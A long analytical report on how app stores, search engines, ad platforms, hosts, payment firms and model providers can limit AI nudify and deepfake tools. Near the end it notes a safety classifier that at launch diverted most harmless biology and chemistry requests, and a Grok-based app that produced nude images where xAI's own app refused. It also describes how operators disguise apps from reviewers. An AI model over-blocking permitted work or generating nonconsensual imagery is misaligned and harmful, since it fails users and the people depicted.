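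The store listings did not help distinguish safe apps from unsafe ones. None mentioned nudity, and Daffalla and colleagues found no significant link between an app's safety and its popularity, terms of service or privacy policy. A store therefore has to test the apps to find the unsafe ones. Three academics tested 155 by hand, so Apple and Google seem easily able to check a sample of image apps regularly.

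The failure rate was higher on Apple's store (68 of 85 apps, or 80%) than on Google's (41 of 70, or 59%). Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain the difference, because Google required generative AI apps to block forbidden content and Apple had no such rule. The two stores may also attract different developers. Most of the apps tested on Google's store still broke its rule.

### What 5.5 billion downloads measure

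The October figure of 5.5 billion downloads equals about two-thirds of the world's population. It covers each app's whole lifetime, including any downloads from before the app could digitally undress people. Like other download totals, it doesn't measure misuse.

A single popular app can greatly change a download total. According to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used to make deepfake nudes* (2026), the unsafe apps in the Cornell and Georgetown test had almost 60 million downloads from Google's store. Another app, which failed on only one of the four pairs of pictures and which Daffalla and colleagues classed as partially safe, had over 100 million. Including it would raise the total to roughly 160 million or more.

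The revenue figures also suggest that the October audit covered a different mix of apps. Revenue per download was about 17 cents for the January apps, 25 cents for the April apps and 71 cents for the October ones. The broader search terms probably brought in large commercial photo and video editors, which earn most of their money from ordinary customers.

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that earning commission on app revenue may have made Apple and Google less vigilant. At the full 30% rate, their share of the January apps' revenue would be about $35 million, which is very little for companies of their size. Their share for the October apps could be as much as $1.2 billion, but most of that would come from uses that nobody objects to. The group has no direct evidence of a motive, and superficial vetting of apps could produce the same result.

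Downloads are still a useful measure of reach. They show that a tool capable of abuse is already on many phones, where a teenager could discover what it does without looking for a nudify app.

### How apps get past review

Some developers hide sexual deepfake tools from app store reviewers. In early November 2026, WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of them posing as language tutors, workout coaches or pet-photo editors. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout Tools* (2026) summarises the investigation and how Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics explained the disguise to WIRED. When someone downloads one of the apps, it sends a server the user's language, a unique identifier and a record of where the user came from. The server's response determines whether the app shows the harmless version or a web page for making sexual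 deepfakes.

Arriving through an ad on Facebook or Instagram was apparently one of the triggers for the explicit version. Apple gave WIRED a slightly different explanation, saying that the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers later replaced the web content the apps display (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*).

A second review a month later would catch developers who switch an app's content after approval. It could miss an app whose server chooses a version for each user, because a reviewer who opens the app without tapping the ad may see pet portraits every time. The 2026 audits probably missed apps of this kind too, because auditors who find an app by searching the store don't tap the ad either.

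The figure of 400 includes websites, so it isn't a count of apps in the stores. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive deepfake tools* (2026).

Age ratings fail because both stores rely on what developers tell them. In April, 31 of the nudify apps had ratings that made them available to minors. Google responded that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on its store, but the coalition also starts from the developer's answers. One face-swap app in the January audit was rated for all ages on Google's store and for users 17 and over on Apple's.

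Incorrect age ratings also undermine parental controls. On two of its October accounts for a 13-year-old, the Tech Transparency Project allowed only apps rated suitable for that age and required a parent account to approve every download. Dozens of nudify apps were still available. A parent who sees that an app is rated for all ages has little reason to refuse it.

General-purpose tools are harder to deal with because an app's developer may not know what they can do. The group found an app built on xAI's Grok model that made a topless picture of a woman. The app's developer, in Tokyo, said he had not known Grok would produce such pictures, and he tightened the settings. xAI's own Grok app refused when the researchers tried the same thing there that spring, so the safeguard was evidently in xAI's app but missing from the developer's.

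An audit can lead such developers to restrict their apps. One Polish developer released a stricter Android version of a dressing-up app while the January report was being prepared. Two other apps that had made nude pictures in January produced nothing more revealing than a bikini when the researchers retested them for the April report.

Even an app store's own investigation can miss a problem. After the January audit, Google investigated the most downloaded face-swap app in the Cornell and Georgetown sample and confirmed that it was "in full compliance" with store policy, according to the app's lawyer. Daffalla and colleagues found that the app rejected three of their image pairs but accepted the one showing a man with darker skin.

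Removing an app from a store doesn't affect phones that already have it. The apps that Apple and Google removed during the October audit kept working on the test phones. Most face-swap apps edit pictures on the developer's server. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies mention face data, 81 process it remotely and 17 on the phone. Once installed, an app that relies on a server can keep making pictures until the developer or the hosting company shuts the server down.

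### What pressure achieved

Apple and Google usually acted after a journalist, campaigner or public official gave them a list.

| 2026 | Who applied pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project and CNBC | Apple removed 27 apps and Google removed 31 |
| April | Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg News | Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | Apple removed three of eight apps and warned the developers of four more; Google removed all five |
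| October | Tech Transparency Project | Apple changed its rules; Google suspended apps and restricted search terms |
| November | WIRED | Apple removed 19 apps, and Google also removed some |

The two companies also removed 43 apps that the publication Indicator had flagged. They did not remove X or Grok in January, when three US senators and a coalition of campaign groups asked them to. The table leaves out apps that the companies found themselves, and Apple says it rejects many nudify apps before users see them. Without figures for those rejections, outsiders can't tell what share of nudify apps gets through.

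San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters to Apple and Google on July 16. He wanted the companies to cut ties with the developers of 13 face-swap apps and stop taking a share of their income, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps from the App Store* reports that Apple removed three apps and said it was closing the developer accounts behind them. TechSpot reports that Google also removed apps.

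The letters focus on payments because an American law known as Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, and courts have often applied it to app stores. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* explains that Chiu is trying to get around this protection by treating the stores as businesses that process the sales and take a cut. According to the letters, California law prohibits supporting services that create deepfake pornography. The companies removed most of the apps without a court ruling on Chiu's argument.

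Apple announced its October changes three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The new rules prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and are stricter about hidden or undocumented features. Apple had previously relied on broader bans on pornographic or "just plain creepy" content. The new wording should make removals easier to justify, but it may still be arguable whether it covers a face-swap app that merely fails to refuse such requests. A rule against hidden features also doesn't help reviewers find the apps that have them, such as those in the disguised network WIRED exposed about two weeks later.

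Blocking search terms has had a more visible effect. In March, ISD easily found nudify apps in both stores by searching for common terms. In June, the same searches no longer returned them, which ISD took as a sign that both stores had acted. But in October, the Tech Transparency Project found 135 such apps.

Both findings can be right, because blocking a search term makes an app harder to find but doesn't remove it. In April, searches for "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude" led to working apps, and by October both stores had blocked all three terms. The group found its 135 apps through other words, including ordinary descriptions of photo and video editing. Some apps may also have entered or returned to the stores between June and October.

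The blocks probably stop people who give up after one obvious search. They also prevent the stores from suggesting search terms that lead to more nudify apps. In April, Apple's suggestions for partly typed searches led the researchers to nine more of these apps, and Google's led them to two. Nobody has published data on how many people stop looking after a blocked search, so the effect on misuse is unknown.

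### Web search

Nudify websites don't depend on app stores, but they still have to attract visitors. ISD estimated how people reached the ten most visited sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Source of visit | Visits (millions) | Share of all visits | Share without direct visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (typed address or bookmark) | 84.5 | 52.5% | – |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% | 53% |
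| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% | 34% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% | 8% |
| Display ads | 4.4 | 2.7% | 6% |

The last column is a rough guide to how new customers arrive, since most people who go straight to a site presumably know it already. However, some regular customers type a site's name into a search engine, and some direct visitors may have learned the address from an ad or a friend. Search accounts for about half of the visits that aren't direct.

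Search engines have made these sites easy to find. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media and Search Engines* describes tests by Puglielli and Craanen, who entered three obvious terms into Google, Yahoo and Bing. Every search returned at least one tool in the first 20 results, and on Bing the first results for all three terms were tools. These results were unpaid. Search ads brought the ten sites in ISD's later study only 1,406 visits in three months.

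Removing nudify sites from search results would help, but people could still find them through other pages that link to them. ISD found that articles and websites linking to nudify tools appeared prominently in every search engine it tried. Some of these articles list the "best" undressing apps and then advise readers to use them only with consent. Search engines would have to demote these lists too, without hiding news, research and advice for victims that use the same words.

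A search company could measure the benefit by removing some sites earlier than others and comparing their traffic. Neither study includes such a test. If every visitor who now arrives through search gave up, the ten sites would lose a quarter of their visits at once, and perhaps more later as fewer new people became regular customers. However, some of those visitors would reach the sites another way.

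### Advertising on social media

Links on social media brought the ten sites 5.8 million visits, mostly from mainstream platforms. YouTube sent 1.82 million, X sent 1.3 million, and Facebook and Instagram together sent about 855,000. ISD found YouTube videos that promoted particular nudify apps and offered discount codes, although YouTube bans links to sexually explicit sites. Automated accounts seem to have posted much of the promotion on X. Puglielli and Craanen counted 289,660 mentions of nudify tools on the platform over five years, more than 70% of all the mentions they found.

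Paid ads matter more for phone apps than these figures suggest, because ISD measured visits only to websites. Greece Fact Check (2026) traced 20 services advertised on Meta's platforms in the European Union and found that 16 of the ads led to Google's app store, one to Apple's and three to websites. A service can therefore reach customers because Meta failed to stop its ad and Google failed to stop its app.

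In June 2025, Meta announced new technology to detect ads for nudify apps. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project and Indicator counted 4,215 more ads in the next three months, which reached an estimated 359,547 people in the EU and Britain, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 85 people per ad, so the number of ads is a poor measure of how many people saw them. Operators seem to run many small ads from many accounts. When Meta blocked ads for one website, the operators had often already run hundreds more from new pages.

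A later audit by Indicator found 11,336 ads on Facebook and Instagram from February 2026 onwards. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but that figure overstates the benefit, because an ad removed after its campaign ends has already reached its audience and Meta has been paid for it. The share of views that Meta prevented would be a better measure, but outsiders can't calculate it.

At least 5,909 of those ads, just over half, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have caught many of them without new technology by checking new ads against a list of those names. It replied that criminals keep adapting to get around its moderation. That is true of operators who open new accounts, but it doesn't explain why ads for known websites got through.

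In an earlier audit of 4,431 ads, Indicator found that some appeared to send people to services that never delivered the promised pictures. Ad counts therefore somewhat overstate the supply of nudify tools, but they still show what Meta's review allows.

The agencies that place the ads are part of the problem. Chinese companies buy nearly all their advertising on Meta through eleven authorised resellers, one of which is GatherOne. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* reports that 210 Facebook pages listing GatherOne as advertiser and payer had run 30,800 ads in the EU for face-swap and other AI apps. The group confirmed that 43 of these pages had run more than 7,600 ads for apps that could digitally undress women.

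Meta had removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising. One page ran another 340 ads after Meta had acted against an earlier one for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. After the report was published, GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for AI nudify, face-swap and "girlfriend" services. A reseller's refusal could do more than the removal of individual ads because it affects every page an advertiser might open through that reseller, though the advertiser can still try the other ten resellers.

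Chiu also wrote to Meta in September 2026. *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026) cites another Tech Transparency Project report, on 332 ads containing apparent child abuse imagery. Of these, 182 led to apps that the group had confirmed could undress people or put them into sex videos. When the group reported 129 ads that were still running, Meta took at least a week to review them and decided that 73 did not break its rules. In some cases it removed one ad and kept an identical one. Meta had said in August that many of the ads found earlier predated a new system for blocking them at upload, but Chiu points out that hundreds of the ads in the later report ran after that.

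Meta says it banned the operator of the network that WIRED exposed in 2025, but the operator's explicit ads were still appearing on Meta's platforms in 2026. Blocking those ads would have reduced the number of customers and might also have kept some of the app's users from reaching its deepfake generator, since clicking an ad seems to have been one of the things that unlocked it. Someone who found the same app by browsing the store might have seen only a tool for editing pet photos.

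## Hosting, model libraries and payments

A nudify site that loses its advertisements can still serve its existing customers. If it loses its server, its web address or its way of collecting money, it has to find a replacement or shut down. Companies and police have cut off such services several times since 2017. One large site closed for good, while others were back within hours.

### What makes a chokepoint strong

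A chokepoint is strong if few companies supply the service, a replacement is hard to find, and the supplier can see the abuse and is willing to act on it. Encryption certificates, the small files websites need so that browsers can set up a secure connection, meet the first condition well but are still a poor chokepoint. ISD found that two issuers, Google Trust Services and Let's Encrypt, had supplied the certificates for 88% of the 181 nudify sites on its list. But both issue certificates automatically, for free and with minimal identity checks, so a site that lost one could probably get another quickly. The issuers also never handle the pictures.

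A rough formula shows how the conditions combine:

lasting fall in use = share of use that depends on the supplier × share of it that the supplier finds and cuts off × share that doesn't come back

Suppose a company carries 60% of the traffic to nudify sites and cuts off half of it (these numbers are invented). If four-fifths of the lost users soon return through another supplier, use falls by only 6% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2). If replacements are so hard to find that only a fifth return, use falls by 24%, even though the company's market share is the same.

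### Who keeps nudify sites online

Most nudify sites use the same few mainstream suppliers.

| Service | Largest suppliers on ISD's list | What a site would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Content delivery and protection | Cloudflare (58% of sites) | Fast loading, and a shield against denial-of-service attacks |
| Hosting of the visible pages | Vercel (16%) | The pages, until the operator moves them |
| Web address registration | Namecheap (36%), GoDaddy (12%), Cloudflare (12%) | The address that customers know |
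| Tag management | Google Tag Manager (51%) | A tool for managing visitor tracking and advertising code |

An earlier Indicator audit of 85 nudify sites, which Ding and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

There are fewer operators than sites. Nine domains on ISD's list shared an internet address and a browser icon, and another ten shared a Vercel address. A single supplier could therefore take down several sites at once. However, the operators can move quickly because most use software that makes it easy to set up the same site elsewhere. ISD concludes that lasting disruption would probably require several suppliers to act together.

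The suppliers may not know what they are supporting, and ISD found nothing to suggest that they do. Registration records hid the owner of 80% of the domains, and company records don't help much in identifying owners either. One of the busiest sites has a company registered in England, at an address that includes a house in Norwich, and another in Belize, while its terms of service specify Estonian law. The company that collects the money is separate from the one that provides the service.

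Neither audit tested what happens when a supplier withdraws. Their figures show how many sites one company's decision would affect, but not how many would stay offline. Losing Google's sign-in button might only mean that new customers have to choose a password. Existing customers would have more trouble if they could no longer use credits they had paid for.

### How the money reaches the operators

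Card companies look like a better chokepoint than hosting companies because there are few of them and most customers have no other convenient way to pay online. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to actively look for sellers of sexual deepfakes and refuse to serve them.

However, these companies may not see the sale. ISD found the names or code of Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but did not check whether the sites could take payments through them. When it followed the payment process on 28 of the busier sites, it found that card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer pays through an ordinary card form, and the operator receives cryptocurrency. To the bank, this can look like a purchase from a currency exchange instead of a payment to a nudify site.

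ISD's automated scan found references to cryptocurrency on 24 of the 181 sites. The true number is probably higher, because some payment services create a new receiving address for every sale, which a scan can't detect. At least four of the 28 sites also took Stars, Telegram's in-app currency.

One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies and also recruits "dealers", who take payments through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo, Cash App and Revolut and pass the money on to the site. The site advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for this work. If a payment app closed a dealer's account, the site could recruit another dealer through the same public form.

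Operators can use these arrangements to work around the card companies, but someone has to pay the intermediaries and dealers, and a customer who wanted to spend a few dollars may give up when asked to buy cryptocurrency. Booters, the websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, provide some evidence that payment obstacles reduce business, since their revenue fell sharply after PayPal cut them off. The drop in revenue doesn't show whether attacks also fell, though, and nobody has published a similar before-and-after comparison for nudify sites.

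### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later, MrDeepFakes closed. Ding and colleagues put the site's membership at more than 650,000. Its operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that they could not continue because of the data loss.

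If the operators told the truth, this supplier was unusually hard to replace because it held data they could not recover. A site that loses only its web address can buy a new one within hours. No outsider has identified the supplier, and it is not known whether the coming law influenced its decision.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines whether activity on MrDeepFakes moved to three other sites where people share sexual deepfakes. One is 4chan, and the paper calls the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. It treats the House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes as a single event because they happened too close together to separate.

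Each site has sections for different kinds of sexual material. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts in the sections most closely linked to deepfakes and compared the counts with a synthetic control built from other sections of the same site, which have the same rules, technical faults and seasonal changes.

1. Take the weekly posts in the deepfake section for the 25 weeks before the House vote. Give each of the other sections a weight, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted total follows the deepfake section as closely as possible.
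2. Keep those weights fixed and calculate the same weighted total for the 23 weeks after the vote. This is the estimate of what the deepfake section would have done without the event.
3. Subtract the estimate from the actual number of posts each week and average the differences.

A gap could also appear by chance, so the researchers ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each of the other sections as if the event had affected it. For every section, they divided the average squared weekly gap after the event by the average before it. In the deepfake section of Website A, this ratio was 79, so the typical gap was about nine times (the square root of 79) as large after the event as before. No other section there had a higher ratio. If the event had made no difference, the deepfake section would have had a 1 in 27 chance (0.037) of ranking first of the 27.

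| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
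| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap was about half of the average weekly posts over the whole study on Website A, a third on 4chan and a ninth in the AI-generated section of Website B. The 4chan figure includes replies. Threads on that board average about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts would mean around 280 extra threads if threads stayed the same length. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and classed 86% as requests for AI-made sexual images of real people.

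### What caused the increase

These results are good evidence that deepfake sharing on the three sites did not collapse after MrDeepFakes closed, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increases, partly because of the timing.

On Website A, posts began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, before either the vote or the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with a start date of 16 March, a deadline for websites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week, but the placebo-test ratio rose from 79 to 635, so the earlier date fits the data much better. Users may have been reacting to the new laws in advance, as the researchers suggest, but the closure of MrDeepFakes cannot have caused the early rise because it had not yet happened.

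The 4chan results are harder to interpret because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back only three days before the House vote. The method should allow for an outage that affected every section, but people who post requests may have returned faster than people who post other material. With only ten sections to compare, the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, so no result could have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

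The number of posts in Website B's AI-generated section may not be a good measure of deepfakes, since the label covers anything made with AI and could include pictures of invented people. The site has a separate label for pictures altered to look like somebody else, and the number of posts with that label did not change significantly. Posts in the celebrity section fell slightly, but the drop was not significant either. Users choose these labels themselves, so some may have stopped using the more incriminating ones.

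Better AI tools could explain much of the growth without any displacement. Most of the comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, so if image and video models improved during 2025, AI sections would have grown faster even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. MrDeepFakes had accumulated 48,734 posts when researchers collected its records in late 2023, or roughly 160 a week since it opened. Website A alone had an extra 737 posts a week, more than four times as many. MrDeepFakes was probably busier by 2025, and a video takes more work than a picture, but its former contributors are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

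The study measured sharing on other sites, not total abuse. It can't show how much activity disappeared with MrDeepFakes, how many of its viewers found another source, or whether more people used nudify apps. Someone who makes a picture with an app and sends it to a group chat would not appear in the data. The closure could have reduced total abuse while posts on these three sites rose, or total abuse could have grown faster than the posts.

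The remaining sites may also be harder to close in the same way. Website A appears to ignore requests to remove content. It also uses several domain registrars and regularly changes some of its suppliers, which makes it less dependent on any one company.

### Civitai removes real people

Civitai, a site where users share image models and LoRA files, is a different kind of chokepoint because people use its files to generate images on their own computers. By 2025 it was the main public source of files for imitating real people. Hawkins and colleagues counted over 34,000 models labelled "celebrity" there, with almost 15 million downloads. Civitai prohibited sexual deepfakes, but *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* reports that users still posted paid requests for them.

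Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai stopped people earning money from content showing real people in April 2025 and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. But its card processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content and stopped handling its payments from 23 May, LA Weekly reports. Users could then no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card.

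On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also mentions European AI rules and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The ban also covered harmless material, such as fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Such a broad rule is easier to enforce because moderators can check whether a file imitates a real person without having to predict how someone will later use it privately.

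Users had time to save the files. They had begun organising an archive in early May, and Civitai let uploaders keep access to their models for a short period after the announcement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. That is about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though the archivists may have saved the most popular ones first. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the ban also could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

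Other users moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art. In July, it too restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies could therefore restrict the activity even after it moved to another site, which a single hosting company can't do.

The bans caused some shortage. In the 4chan threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, one user wrote in July that people had been making new celebrity files privately since the Civitai ban, and that files for two women were impossible to find. Another asked in September where to get more than the thread's guides offered. People who could train a LoRA themselves could carry on, but the removal brought back a barrier that packaging had lowered for those who could only download one.

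Mentions of models, LoRA files and other resources in the same threads rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that activity may have moved from Civitai to 4chan. However, their data begin on 9 June, after Civitai's ban, so they can't show how common such mentions were before it. The rise also came about two months after the ban and in the same weeks as Tensor.Art's decision, which could explain the rise equally well. Mentions are hard to interpret because people talk about files both when they are sharing them and when they can't find them. The study did not measure whether people made fewer images.

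Civitai later regained card payments by launching a version called Civitai Green with the payment company Stripe. Civitai credits its moderation system for making that possible. This is how pressure on payments is supposed to work, but it depends on the company having legitimate customers it wants to keep. A nudify site can't offer to remove images of real people without closing its business. Its customers also have little use for a library like Civitai, since they only need to upload a photograph.

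### When an app stopped guaranteeing rewards

Nudify apps also depend on customers who promote them in return for free credits. In the Reddit communities that Medeiros and colleagues studied, one app received the most mentions until October 2025. That month, its operator added a clause to the app's terms letting it end any reward programme and delete users' credits at any time. Mentions then fell steeply, and most of the later ones were complaints from users who had lost their credits.

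The explanation is plausible because the promotion depended on many people who each did very little, with the average promoter posting referral links only 2.4 times. Casual promoters have little reason to continue once the reward is uncertain. But the study covers a single app with no comparison group, and something else may have put users off in the same month. Some users moved to other apps. The study also counted mentions, not customers, so the app may have kept most of its business.

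Outsiders could make it harder for operators to pay their promoters. At least 12 of the 181 sites on ISD's list had pages for a referral or commission programme, and one ran its programme on ordinary software sold to online shops. The software's vendor could close that account. The operator would then have to find another way to track what each promoter had earned, and promoters might doubt that they would be paid.

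### Police takedowns of rented attacks

Researchers have measured the effects of takedowns much more thoroughly for booters than for nudify sites. Booters are an imperfect comparison, because police seized their web addresses, while most action against nudify sites has been voluntary.

Vu and colleagues studied the seizures of December 2022 and May 2023 using four counts of attacks. Two came from networks of decoy machines that attackers try to use, one from the security company Netscout, and one from totals that booters publish about themselves. The researchers used a statistical model that allows for trends and seasons. Its results are logarithms, so a coefficient of −0.4991 means that attacks fell to e^(−0.4991), or 61% of the expected level, a drop of 39%. The table converts the other coefficients the same way.

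| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before the first seizures | Weekly attacks after | Estimated change | Change at Christmas 2021, without seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, attack types typical of booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

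All four counts fell significantly after the first seizures. But police acted just before Christmas, when attacks often fall anyway, and two of the counts fell by almost the same amount a year earlier. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. Attacks returned to normal within about six weeks.

Police action hurt individual booters more than the attack totals suggest. Nearly half of those targeted in the first round never returned, and the rest lost most of their visitors. Attacks recovered because customers could switch to other booters. The two largest, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds, and new small ones appeared. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of those sites, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

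Operators were better prepared for the second round of seizures, which had almost no effect on attacks. All 11 booters that police seized in May 2023 came back. Nine of them had been seized before, and they typically needed only an hour to get a newly registered address working. The share of seized addresses registered with Namecheap fell from 82% in the first round to 54% in the second, as some operators moved to companies outside the United States.

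Cloudflare and Namecheap helped the police suspend and redirect the booters' addresses. They are also the largest suppliers of their kind to the nudify sites on ISD's list, so they are evidently technically able to do the same to those sites. Regular customers who go straight to a known address would then see a police notice. If the booters are a guide, many of the sites would return within days but lose most of their visitors, and total use would recover unless the police takedowns also included the largest sites and continued over time.

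A much cheaper approach worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, so a worldwide change in the market is an unlikely explanation. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

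## Computing power and access to models

Someone who downloads a model and runs it alone needs a computer that can run it, but not a web host, an app store or a payment company. An ordinary computer is enough to make fake pictures and cloned voices, so no supplier can refuse them. The most capable language models need equipment that few people could afford to buy, so whoever rents out that equipment, or runs the model on it, can set conditions.

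### What each kind of model needs

Memory is usually the main obstacle to running a model. A computer has to hold all of the model's parameters in memory at once, and each typically takes up between half a byte and two bytes. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) presents an open-weight image model with 6 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 58 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each.

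Kimi K3 divides most of its parameters among 896 "experts" and uses only 16 of them for each token. This reduces calculation a lot but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a program for running such models, Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips.

Image models now fit on phones. In *DreamLite*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) shrank a design from 2.5 billion parameters to 389 million by removing some layers and narrowing others, then trained the model to produce a picture in four rounds of noise removal. It can also edit an existing photograph from a written instruction, which most earlier image models for phones couldn't do.

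Voice models are small too. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) released the weights and code for a cloning model with 886 million parameters, described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*. A clean recording of the speaker may now be harder to get than the hardware. *Alania-2* (2026) reports that, with a Turkish cloning system, the clone's similarity to the speaker rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to about 0.65 with 20 to 30 seconds. Background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech made the system skip 29–49% of the words.

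| Task | Source | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a photograph | Feng and colleagues | A smartphone | Under a second |
| Make a realistic picture | *Z-Image* | A graphics card with under 16 GB of memory | Under a second on a data-centre chip |
| Train a LoRA | Hawkins and colleagues | A graphics card with 24 GB | As little as 15 minutes |
| Clone a voice | Clark and colleagues | A laptop or smartphone | Real time |
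| Run a leading language model | vLLM | Eight B300 chips | 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 similar chips |

Restricting sales of new chips would do little to limit misuse of image and voice generators, because people already own the hardware they need. It could do more to limit misuse of language models, but only for a time. An August 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, a collection by the AI-tracking group Epoch AI, found that models small enough for a home graphics card trail the best AI by a year or less. If that still holds, an ability that needs a data-centre server today will be available on a gaming computer within about a year.

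### Rented processors

People can rent the server instead of buying it. Hyperstack, a company that rents out processors, got Kimi K3 working on 32 older Nvidia H100 chips at $64 an hour. The model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. An eight-hour day would cost about $500, which is a lot of money for a curious teenager but not for a fraudster.

Companies that rent out servers are also making models easier to set up. In *Kimi K3*, Vast.ai offers templates that let a customer pick a version of the model, choose the hardware and start the model. A novice who rents a server this way skips most of the installation, though an ordinary chatbot is still easier to use.

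A rental company normally knows the customer's account and payment details, which chips they rented and for how long. It doesn't need to see what they make, and many legitimate customers rent a private server to keep their data private. *Z-Image* assumes that a data-centre chip rents for $2 an hour. At that price, a 15-minute LoRA job costs 50 cents, and the bill doesn't show whether the resulting file depicts a company mascot or a classmate. An order for 32 H100s stands out much more, so checking the identities of customers who place such large orders would be more practical than checking everyone's.

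In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but more than a year later it had not adopted the rule. Such a check would help police trace someone after a crime more than it would prevent one, because a name and a bank card don't reveal what the customer plans to run.

If the unidentified supplier that MrDeepFakes blamed for its closure was a cloud company, that would be a case of one stopping misuse.

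### What the developer of a hosted model can do

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has more options for limiting misuse. It can train the model to refuse, check each request, ban accounts, ask users who they are or limit who gets access. Refusals slowed some participants in RAND's hacking trial, and most of the visible abuse on X stopped within a week of xAI restricting Grok.

Anthropic added another safeguard when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check the conversation for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they find one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions. Some users were affected much more than others, because at launch the classifiers diverted most requests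 about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

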